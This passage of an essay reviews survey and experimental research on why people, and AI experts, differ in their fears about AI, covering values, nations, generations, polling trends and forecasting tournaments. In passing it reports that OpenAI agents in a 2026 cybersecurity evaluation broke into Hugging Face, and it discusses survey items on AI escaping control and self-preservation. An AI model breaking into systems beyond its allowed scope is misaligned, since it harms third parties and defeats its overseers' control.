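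The researchers trained a model on 287 survey fields to predict who would call AI good for humanity. The best predictor was a single question about whether science and technology make the world better or worse. When given one favourable and one unfavourable respondent chosen at random, the model ranked the favourable one higher 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Smaller studies also suggest that opinions about science and nature matter more than religion or politics. In two Dutch samples with 614 participants, *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023) found that people who considered themselves spiritual were more sceptical about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing, partly because they had less faith in science. Religious people were consistently more sceptical only about gene editing. Bastiaan Rutjens, one of the researchers, says in CORDIS's *Why such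 distrust in science* that political ideology and religiosity are usually not the main sources of scepticism about AI. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) identified trust in science, experience with chatbots, and a preference for precaution or unrestricted innovation as key correlates of Americans' concern about AI.

The Dutch study also found that people who disliked tampering with nature were more sceptical about all three technologies. Kirsch's Anthropocene anti-humanists presumably share that dislike, but so do many people who simply want humans to live more modestly. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the wish for humans to disappear.

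To compare these results, the following table shows how many percentage points of variation each set of predictors explained beyond what the rest of the model did. (The value profiles were the only predictor in their analysis.)

| Study | Predictors | Outcome | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Four values, including techno-scepticism | AI will benefit society | 15 points |
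| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | The same four values | The government should regulate AI | 12 points |
| Stein and colleagues | Five main personality traits | General attitude to AI | 8 points |
| Stein and colleagues | Conspiracy mentality | General attitude to AI | 4 points |
| Stein and colleagues | Three dark traits | General attitude to AI | About 1 point |
| Flanders and Nungsari | Eleven value profiles | AI is good or bad for humanity | 0.7 points |

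The gap between the top and bottom of the table exaggerates the real difference. The structural equation model partly corrects for noise in people's answers, which raises its figures. Grouping quite different people together lowers the profiles' figures, as does predicting an answer with only two options. It is also unclear how much of the 15 points comes from individualism and egalitarianism and how much from techno-scepticism.

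Opinions of technology seem to predict opinions of AI better than broad values do. This is partly because AI is a technology, and someone asked in 2025 whether technology makes the world better may already have been thinking of AI. Dang and colleagues dropped an item about technological change from their declinism scale for this reason. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI raises its own questions about surveillance, opacity and delegated decisions, so people's opinions of AI and of technology can differ. That is true, but it doesn't show how many people distinguish between the two.

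The model also depends less on the science question than its first place suggests. Without it, the model still ranked the pair correctly 74.7% of the time, losing only about 8% of its advantage over guessing. The other answers, such as those on education, email use, immigration and willingness to let experts decide, must together contain much of the same information. Broad values may therefore have some influence on views of AI by shaping what people think of technology in general, although one survey can't show which opinion came first.

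### Distrust of the companies building AI

Techno-scepticism also includes a judgement about companies, since one of its four items is that the makers of new technology care more about profit than about people's lives. Research cited by Coelho and colleagues links general trust in people to positive attitudes to AI, and distrust of corporations to negative ones. These are separate attitudes. Many people trust their neighbours but not technology companies, so distrust of corporations is weak evidence of a poor opinion of humanity.

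Distrust of institutions could make people either more or less favourable to AI. Flanders and Nungsari describe a "stewardship" route, in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, and a "substitution" route, in which they welcome it as a replacement for institutions they distrust. Their results contain hints of both. The secular individualists, who had the most favourable view of AI, had relatively little confidence in institutions, and the "institution-trusting civic joiners" were less favourable, at 56.4%. But among the secular individualists, those with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace an institution, so it can't confirm either route.

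Distrust of AI companies can also be part of a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk. Two people might both think there is a 40% chance that companies will build an AI capable of escaping human control. They might also agree that such an AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if its makers were careful and a 50% chance if they were careless. The first person is 90% confident that the companies will be careful, and so puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.40 × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50), or about 4%. The second is only 20% confident, which gives about 16%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four only because they disagree about how likely the companies are to be careful.

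A researcher who treated this distrust as a bias and controlled for it would remove the second person's main reason for concern from the analysis. Whether the distrust is a bias depends on where it came from. It could be a general suspicion of business that the person held long before ChatGPT, or a conclusion drawn from what AI companies have done.

Surveys could help separate judgements about AI companies from a broader worldview by asking about several kinds of organisation. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, already measure trust in AI separately from trust in the companies. Adding questions about supermarkets, banks and drug makers would show whether a respondent distrusts AI companies in particular or large companies in general. Someone who distrusts only AI companies has probably formed a judgement about them, while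 someone who distrusts every large company is more likely to be expressing a worldview, though that person could still be right about AI companies.

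## Differences between countries, generations and years

If a gloomy outlook makes people afraid of AI, people should be most afraid in the gloomiest countries, age groups and years. Pollsters have published far more about whole populations than about individuals who answered questions on both their general outlook and AI. However, most of the polls measured only opinions of AI, and a population's average can be a poor guide to the people in it.

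### American opinion in 2026

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% of 2023. Only 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 17% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be positive and 42% expected it to be negative.

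This pessimism is selective. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy and 5% for relations between the United States and China. About four in ten must therefore have expected AI to help medical research without expecting its overall effect to be positive.

The wording of the question also matters. Just Capital (2026) asked whether AI would be a net positive or a net negative for society within five years, and 66% of the public chose "net positive" in January, up from 58% the previous autumn. Annenberg also offered "equally positive and negative", which 32% chose. This extra option can't explain the whole difference between the surveys, because even if everyone in the Annenberg survey who didn't expect a negative effect had called AI a net positive, the figure would have been only 58%. The different time horizons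 may explain some of the rest, or opinion may have worsened between the two surveys.

In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The share was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans. Democrats may have been gloomier about the country in general under a Republican president. But the parties differed even more on whether AI would increase economic inequality (66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans), so their usual priorities probably explain part of the gap. The published results include no measure of general outlook, so they can't show whether gloom about the country also contributed.

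### Gloomy countries and worried countries

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries in which negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested to Gault that where worry and stress are already high, this "broader emotional climate" may affect how people react to AI, but said the data can't separate such an effect from a reaction to AI itself.

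The suggestion is plausible for Palestine, where people are living through a war. It is less plausible for the Netherlands, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland, which also ranked near the top for worry about AI although they are peaceful and prosperous. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

The ranking also changes with the question. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* covers members of Generation Z in 33 countries and territories, surveyed in July and August 2025. In both the United States and India, 40% called the dangers of AI a "very serious" global problem, compared with 13% in China and 12% in Japan. Young Dutch people were among the least alarmed, at 16%, although the Dutch were among the most worried in the other survey. GlobeScan asked about other global problems in the same way, and those answers could show whether young Americans are especially alarmed by AI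 or worried about most global problems.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China to find out how such national differences arise. Each participant read 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do or be like in ten years. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly the ratings of risk and usefulness predicted the overall rating.

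| Measure | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood (−100 to 100) | 22 | 12 |
| Average risk | 18 | 4 |
| Average benefit | 7 | 22 |
| Average overall rating | −12 | 20 |
| Weight of risk in the overall rating | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Weight of benefit in the overall rating | 0.715 | 0.484 |

All the differences in average ratings are statistically significant except the one for likelihood. The German participants were more negative about AI. They saw more risk and less benefit, and they also started from a lower baseline. For a statement with neutral ratings on both risk and benefit, the regression predicted an overall rating of about −10 in Germany and 10 in China. Greater weight on risk does not explain the Germans' negativity, since benefit had about twice the weight of risk in their ratings and the two had nearly equal weight in the Chinese ones.

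A difference in general mood might explain that 20-point gap. Trust in other people probably doesn't explain it, because the two groups had almost the same average on a three-item trust questionnaire (4.01 and 4.03), although the items weren't very consistent with one another. Brauner and colleagues suspect that trust in government is responsible, but they didn't measure it.

The regression also treated each of the 71 statements, rather than each participant, as one case. Its weights therefore show that Germans liked the statements they found useful, but not how any individual weighs a danger against a benefit. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts.

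Two of the statements were about catastrophe, but only about a dozen people in each country would have rated any one statement. German participants rated AI escaping human control as much riskier than Chinese participants did (70 compared with 7). Yet for risk they rated AI destroying humanity at −21 and AI increasing social justice at 83. Either some participants misunderstood the task or the ratings of single statements are too noisy to use.

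*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. The index alone accounted for 48.5% of the variation in acceptance between countries, a correlation of about −0.70.

Kiss and Rosa-García found that each extra point on a country's democracy score went with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI. When they controlled for national income, the make-up of the population and knowledge of AI, this fell to 0.046 but remained statistically significant. Results for trust in AI were similar, but were no longer significant with all the controls. The pattern was much the same with democracy scores from 2017, so a recent effect of AI on democracy is unlikely to explain it.

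One possible reason is that people who are used to unexplained decisions from the authorities mind them less when a machine makes them. People might also be reluctant to criticise a technology that an authoritarian government promotes. The study measured acceptance and did not measure fear of catastrophe or pessimism. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people under worse governments are more suspicious of AI.

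### Why national averages say little about individuals

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people in each of two countries about the future of society and about AI. In Country A, 80 are pessimists, compared with 20 in Country B.

| Country | Pessimists who fear AI | Optimists who fear AI | Everyone who fears AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 80 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 50 of 100 |
| B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 30 of 100 |

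Country A is more pessimistic and more afraid of AI, but within each country pessimists are 25 percentage points less likely to be afraid than optimists. Something other than pessimism, such as heavy press coverage of AI accidents, has raised fear in Country A by 35 points in both groups. A researcher who saw only the national totals would wrongly conclude that pessimism makes people afraid.

A pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The 47-country study therefore doesn't show that a person who cares about democracy will be wary of AI. Comparisons of generations and years can mislead in the same way.

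Pessimism differs from person to person, so the best way to study its effect is to compare people within a country. National averages are more useful for studying things that are the same for everyone in a country, such as its laws or form of government.

### The young and the old

*America's generational divide doesn't apply to technology* (Johnson and Routledge, 2023) argues from survey results that the generations have a lot in common in their attitudes to technology. The Harris Poll and the Human Flourishing Lab of the Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 1,009 adults in June 2023 to test the common belief that the young are enthusiastic about technology and the old are wary of it. The table combines the paper's figures with those in a summary by The Harris Poll.

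| Share who agreed | Gen Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–41) | Gen X (42–57) | Boomers (58–76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in using new technologies | 88% | 89% | 78% | 69% |
| Optimistic about society's future | 64% | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| New technology will have a positive effect on Americans overall | 53% | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| New technology is more likely to drive people apart | 58% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
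| Would like to return to a time before everyone was "plugged in" | 60% | 74% | 73% | 61% |

Older people are less interested in new technology, as the stereotype suggests. But younger people were more likely to think that technology drives people apart, and millennials were the most hopeful about technology while also being among the most eager to return to a time before it.

The survey is unusual in covering both technology and the outlook for society. Generations ranked in the same order on both, with millennials the most optimistic, followed by Gen Z, Gen X and boomers. One would expect this pattern if a general mood affected people's views of technology. However, the two most optimistic generations were also the most likely to say that technology divides people. According to The Harris Poll (2023), only 152 members of Gen Z took part, so their figures have a margin of error of about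 eight points. The questions were also about new technology in general, not an AI catastrophe.

In the United States, young adults were less worried about AI than older people in 2023, but the gap has since narrowed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report Pew Research Center's yearly figures for people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%.

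Young people's longing for the past may not explain this change, because dislike of technology may have caused the longing. TechRadar's *Too many subscriptions, worse products, AI, 'hurtful' algorithms, 'spy' devices* reports an NBC News survey in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 would rather live in the past, with dissatisfaction with modern technology a major reason. Wanting to live in another era seems closer to declinism than to the fondness for one's own past that Dang and colleagues studied. Some of this longing may also be a source of comfort, since the Archbridge Institute found that 62% of Americans find nostalgia for a historical period helpful when they are anxious about the future.

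### Rival explanations for rising concern

Across all ages, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The latest change could be chance, since the new survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the share moved in opposite directions among the young and the middle-aged. The next table shows these changes since 2024, when Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

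| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Change | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% to 55% | +16 | 61% to 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 47% to 51% | +4 | 66% to 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 56% to 47% | −9 | 69% to 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 59% to 59% | 0 | 58% to 63% | +5 |

People aged 50 to 64 became much less concerned, which is hard to explain by a gloomier national mood, because that should have made most age groups more concerned. The young could have become gloomier while the middle-aged became less gloomy, but that claim would need evidence.

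Job fears fit the differences between age groups better, because the groups rank in the same order by how much their expectations of job losses rose and by how much their concern about AI rose. Among adults under 30, Gallup found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share who said it does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a European Commission survey in which fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers, who may have the most trouble replacing a lost job.

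But jobs can't be the only reason for concern. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be more concerned than excited. With only four age groups, the matching order could be a coincidence, and comparing groups doesn't show that the same individuals changed their minds on both questions. Younger people also aren't unusually pessimistic about jobs in every poll. CBS News reported in May 2026 that they were somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses.

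Fear of losing work is also different from general pessimism, although a pessimist may exaggerate the danger. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans between 18 and 34 (27%) think AI has cost them or somebody they know a job, while research suggests such losses are much rarer than people think. Axios blames alarming headlines for part of the mood, but the poll doesn't establish this because it measured beliefs about job losses, not what people had read.

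Real events are another possible cause, but only if they happened before the interviews. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in cannot explain Gallup's figures, which Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered in late July, or Pew's, which appeared in August. Gallup (2026) interviewed people between 4 and 11 May, and Pew did so between 22 and 28 June. GlobeScan published its figures in 2026 but collected them a year before the break-in.

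Whatever caused the rise in Gallup's figures must have happened between that survey and the previous one, conducted on 5–12 May 2025 (Bentley University and Gallup, *2025 Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Report*, 2025). Just Capital found opinion improving between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, so the change may have come in the last few months before the later Gallup survey, although Just Capital's and Gallup's questions differ too much to be sure. Worsening attitudes to business may have contributed. Between the two Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who said businesses have a positive effect on people's lives fell from 65% to 61%, and the share who trusted them to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

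The October polls followed the break-in. ABC News reported that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the most common of the reported fears, and in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. The break-in may well have influenced these answers, but each figure comes from a single poll, and showing a rise would require an earlier poll that asked the same question. The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in October and the 27% of registered voters who called extinction likely in the poll Jain reported are not comparable, because the questions and the samples were different.

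The effect of media coverage is hard to separate from that of events, since most people learned of the break-in from the news. Gault points out that in the months before September, AI company insiders had repeatedly told Americans that the technology could end all life on Earth. Someone who took those warnings seriously could have become more afraid without changing their view of humanity or the future of society. A researcher could test this by interviewing the same people before and after a major story and asking whether they had heard about it.

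Young people's disillusionment with AI doesn't seem to come from using it less. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that about half of Gen Z used AI daily or weekly, about the same share as a year earlier. Daily users were more hopeful than weekly users, but daily users had also become less hopeful.

### When views of AI change a person's outlook

Concern about AI could also cause gloom, particularly about politics, though all these explanations treat it as a result. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics concerning technology, even after the researchers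 controlled for political, social and technology-related factors.

That correlation could mean that unhappiness with the political system leads people to expect the worst from AI. To test whether expectations about AI can also affect people's views of politics, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read about a future in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. Those who read that AI would replace workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI.

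The researchers compared a bleak description with a hopeful one, so the hopeful one may have raised trust as much as the bleak one lowered it. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, notes that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. The study also measured political trust, which is narrower than cultural pessimism, and the descriptions were about jobs, not extinction.

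Dang and colleagues found that writing about decline lowered support for AI research, so there is now experimental evidence that beliefs about decline and attitudes to AI influence each other. If a future survey finds that declinists are more afraid of AI, what they have heard about AI may have made some of them declinists. Young people who expect AI to take their jobs, for instance, have a fairly direct reason to think society is getting worse.

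Opinions of AI may also be connected to other political views. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* identifies a group, 37.5% of respondents, who think AI will replace workers, lower wages and benefit only firms. This group also favoured restricting immigration, possibly because they see newcomers as competitors for a shrinking number of jobs. However, their views on immigration may predate their views on AI.

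News about AI doesn't necessarily affect people's trust in anything else. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short texts about advances in either AI or other sciences. The AI group read about the language abilities of GPT models, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other group read about how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love. After each text, participants rated their agreement with "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

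Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. The last difference is very large, but the texts were hardly equivalent, since a person can accept a finding about hormones and still dislike the idea of a romance with a chatbot. The researchers didn't measure trust before participants read the texts, so the experiment shows that people trusted these AI advances less than the other advances, not that learning about AI reduced their trust in it. Participants also didn't report how much they trusted other people, scientists or institutions.

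Nikolova and Angrisani's results complicate Stein and colleagues' finding that agreeable people like AI more. Participants with above-average agreeableness trusted the non-AI medical advance 0.21 standard deviations more than less agreeable participants did, but they trusted the AI advance no more than the others did.

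## Whether worldview explains disagreement among AI experts

AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe as widely as anyone else. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put it below 1%. Both know how AI systems work, so a difference in technical knowledge can hardly explain so large a gap. They may have very different temperaments or hold different beliefs about AI.

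Researchers have mostly asked AI experts what they believe about AI risk. Nobody seems to have asked them for their p(doom) and also measured their general optimism, declinism or misanthropy. The evidence is therefore indirect, and depends on whether experts disagree in the way that gloomy and cheerful people would.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, most of them contacted because they had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About one in ten of the people invited replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters.

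In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlap. Overall, 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

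The table shows average agreement with some of the statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
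| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were the most worried group and also the most impressed by existing methods. A general belief in decline wouldn't explain their high opinion of those methods, and might well lead to a low one. But the survey had no questions about humanity or the future of society, so it can't show whether the worried experts were also more pessimistic about those.

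### Whether knowledge or worry comes first

Field also asked how well participants knew several AI safety concepts, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on). Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

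The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not having read the safety research.

The relationship is weaker than that contrast implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. A few safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, out of roughly 86 people who gave a profession. They disagreed with that view so much more than everyone else that being a safety researcher correlates with it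 at about −0.39. If they differed as much from the others in their familiarity with instrumental convergence, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15 between familiarity and the view. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's survey.

Worry might also come before knowledge. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that half of them go on to read about AI safety, compared with 10% of the other 800. If the reading changes nobody's mind, the readers will be 100 worried people and 80 unworried ones, so 56% of readers will be worried, compared with 12% of non-readers. There would be a correlation between knowledge and concern in a survey of these researchers, even though the knowledge didn't cause the concern.

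*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general. Field raises the same possibility about the 111 experts.

An experiment within Field's survey could have helped separate these explanations. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, reading them should make people more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This was a weak test, because the passages were short and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage.

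Even if researchers worry about AI risk before they read about it, pessimism needn't be the cause. A researcher might start to worry after watching a program find an unexpected way to cheat at a game, and then look for papers on the subject. That would be a selection effect, but not one caused by the researcher's general outlook on life.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give for their views on AI. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many leading AI researchers, and used large language models to break each guest's remarks about AI into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did this independently, and a third combined their work. Human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. The paper first appeared in December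 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

The method sorts premises into five types:

- factual, about how things are now
- forecast, about how things will be
- causal, about what leads to what
- definitional, about what a word covers
- evaluative, about what is good or bad

It also fills in premises that a speaker needs but never states. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other, and for these the models looked for incompatible premises. Some disagreements depended on another one and would disappear if the speakers settled it. The researchers called the rest "root" disagreements.

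LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually, that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require enormously complex software to run without a bug for a century or more, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance after a failure.

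The next table gives average shares for all the disagreeing pairs on existential risk. (Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder.)

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Only about one in nine of the experts' root disagreements was about values. If anti-humanism divided the experts, their disagreements should be about values, with one guest dreading the end of humanity and another accepting it, as successionists among AI researchers do. The method can detect disagreements about values when they are common. In the debate about whether AI companions are good for people, they made up about a third of the total, because guests disagreed about what a human relationship is worth.

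The result is much less informative about cultural pessimism. A gloomy temperament would show up in forecasts, and the two sides disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected from the share of premises that were forecasts. LeCun may expect gradual progress because of what he knows about neural networks, or because he is a hopeful person who finds reasons for hope convincing. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Guests may also keep unpopular values to themselves in front of a large audience, and the method can recover an unstated premise only if the rest of the argument depends on it.

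### Eight weeks of disagreement

*Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events, to forecast threats to humanity. The AI experts thought extinction from AI far more likely than the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

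The tournament also produced some of the best evidence that general pessimism matters, since participants who rated AI as riskier tended to rate biological and nuclear dangers as riskier too. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reproduces the tournament's forecasts for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave an engineered pathogen a 10.25% chance of causing such a pandemic by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 4%. For a natural pathogen, the figures were 8.14% and 3.62%.

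A low opinion of the people who make dangerous technology can't fully explain the experts' higher figures, because nobody builds natural pathogens. These experts probably specialised in biology rather than AI, so higher figures may be typical of people who study dangers in general. They may see more danger because they know more, or have chosen the subject because they expected the worst. Alternatively, the superforecasters may be complacent.

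In April and May 2023, the Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

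The two groups agreed on more than those numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They were also fairly close on whether AI would eventually cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human wellbeing. They mainly disagreed about when, as the median forecasts show. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

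| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

People who see a 30% chance of such an outcome are not very optimistic about AI. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about the period after 2100. The sceptics also saw a slightly higher chance that people would use AI in ways that cause a large drop in wellbeing this century (4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%). If they had more faith in human beings than the concerned group did, they would presumably have given the lower figure.

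The concerned group's expectations were far from declinist. Its median estimate of the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. So the concerned participants expected AI to be extraordinarily powerful, for good or ill.

These medians are rough because each group had only 11 people, selected for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, who may not resemble other worried experts. The forecasts also predate more than three years of rapid progress in AI.

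### Two ways to multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues did find differences in worldview, but these were about how to reason about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why people should fare better alongside something more intelligent than themselves. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight.

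One participant noticed that the two sides also multiplied the probabilities of different events. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. In an invented example, a sceptic thinks extinction requires five independent failures, each 40% likely, so the chance of extinction is 0.40⁵, or about 1%. A concerned forecaster thinks survival requires five independent successes, each 80% likely, so the chance of survival is 0.80⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of extinction.

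The concerned forecaster is more optimistic about every step, expecting it to go well 80% of the time instead of 60%. That forecaster still ends up with a far higher p(doom), because they think one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and the other forecaster does not. A questionnaire on general optimism could miss this difference completely. Temperament could still affect which list a person thinks to write.

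The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves the influence of personality untested, as a question for future work. It offers only impressions of two traits, neither of them a form of pessimism. The sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which might mean they were more conscientious, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

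A reader who commented on that summary made a useful objection to explaining the disagreement by worldview. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject, they have a general way of thinking, good or bad, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, because there won't be historical evidence for it. Asking the same people to forecast something unrelated to AI would help to settle whether they trust such arguments in general.

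Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. The concerned participants said they would worry much less if prominent alignment researchers (who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) became less worried. The median sceptic would give such a change no weight. The question sceptics found most informative was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Whom people trust depends partly on whom they associate with, so this trust is a social influence on p(doom), though very different from loneliness or despair about civilisation.

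### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a case where arguments about AI moved people's estimates of the risk. If a fixed outlook determined those estimates, arguments should hardly move them. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the danger of extinction from AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

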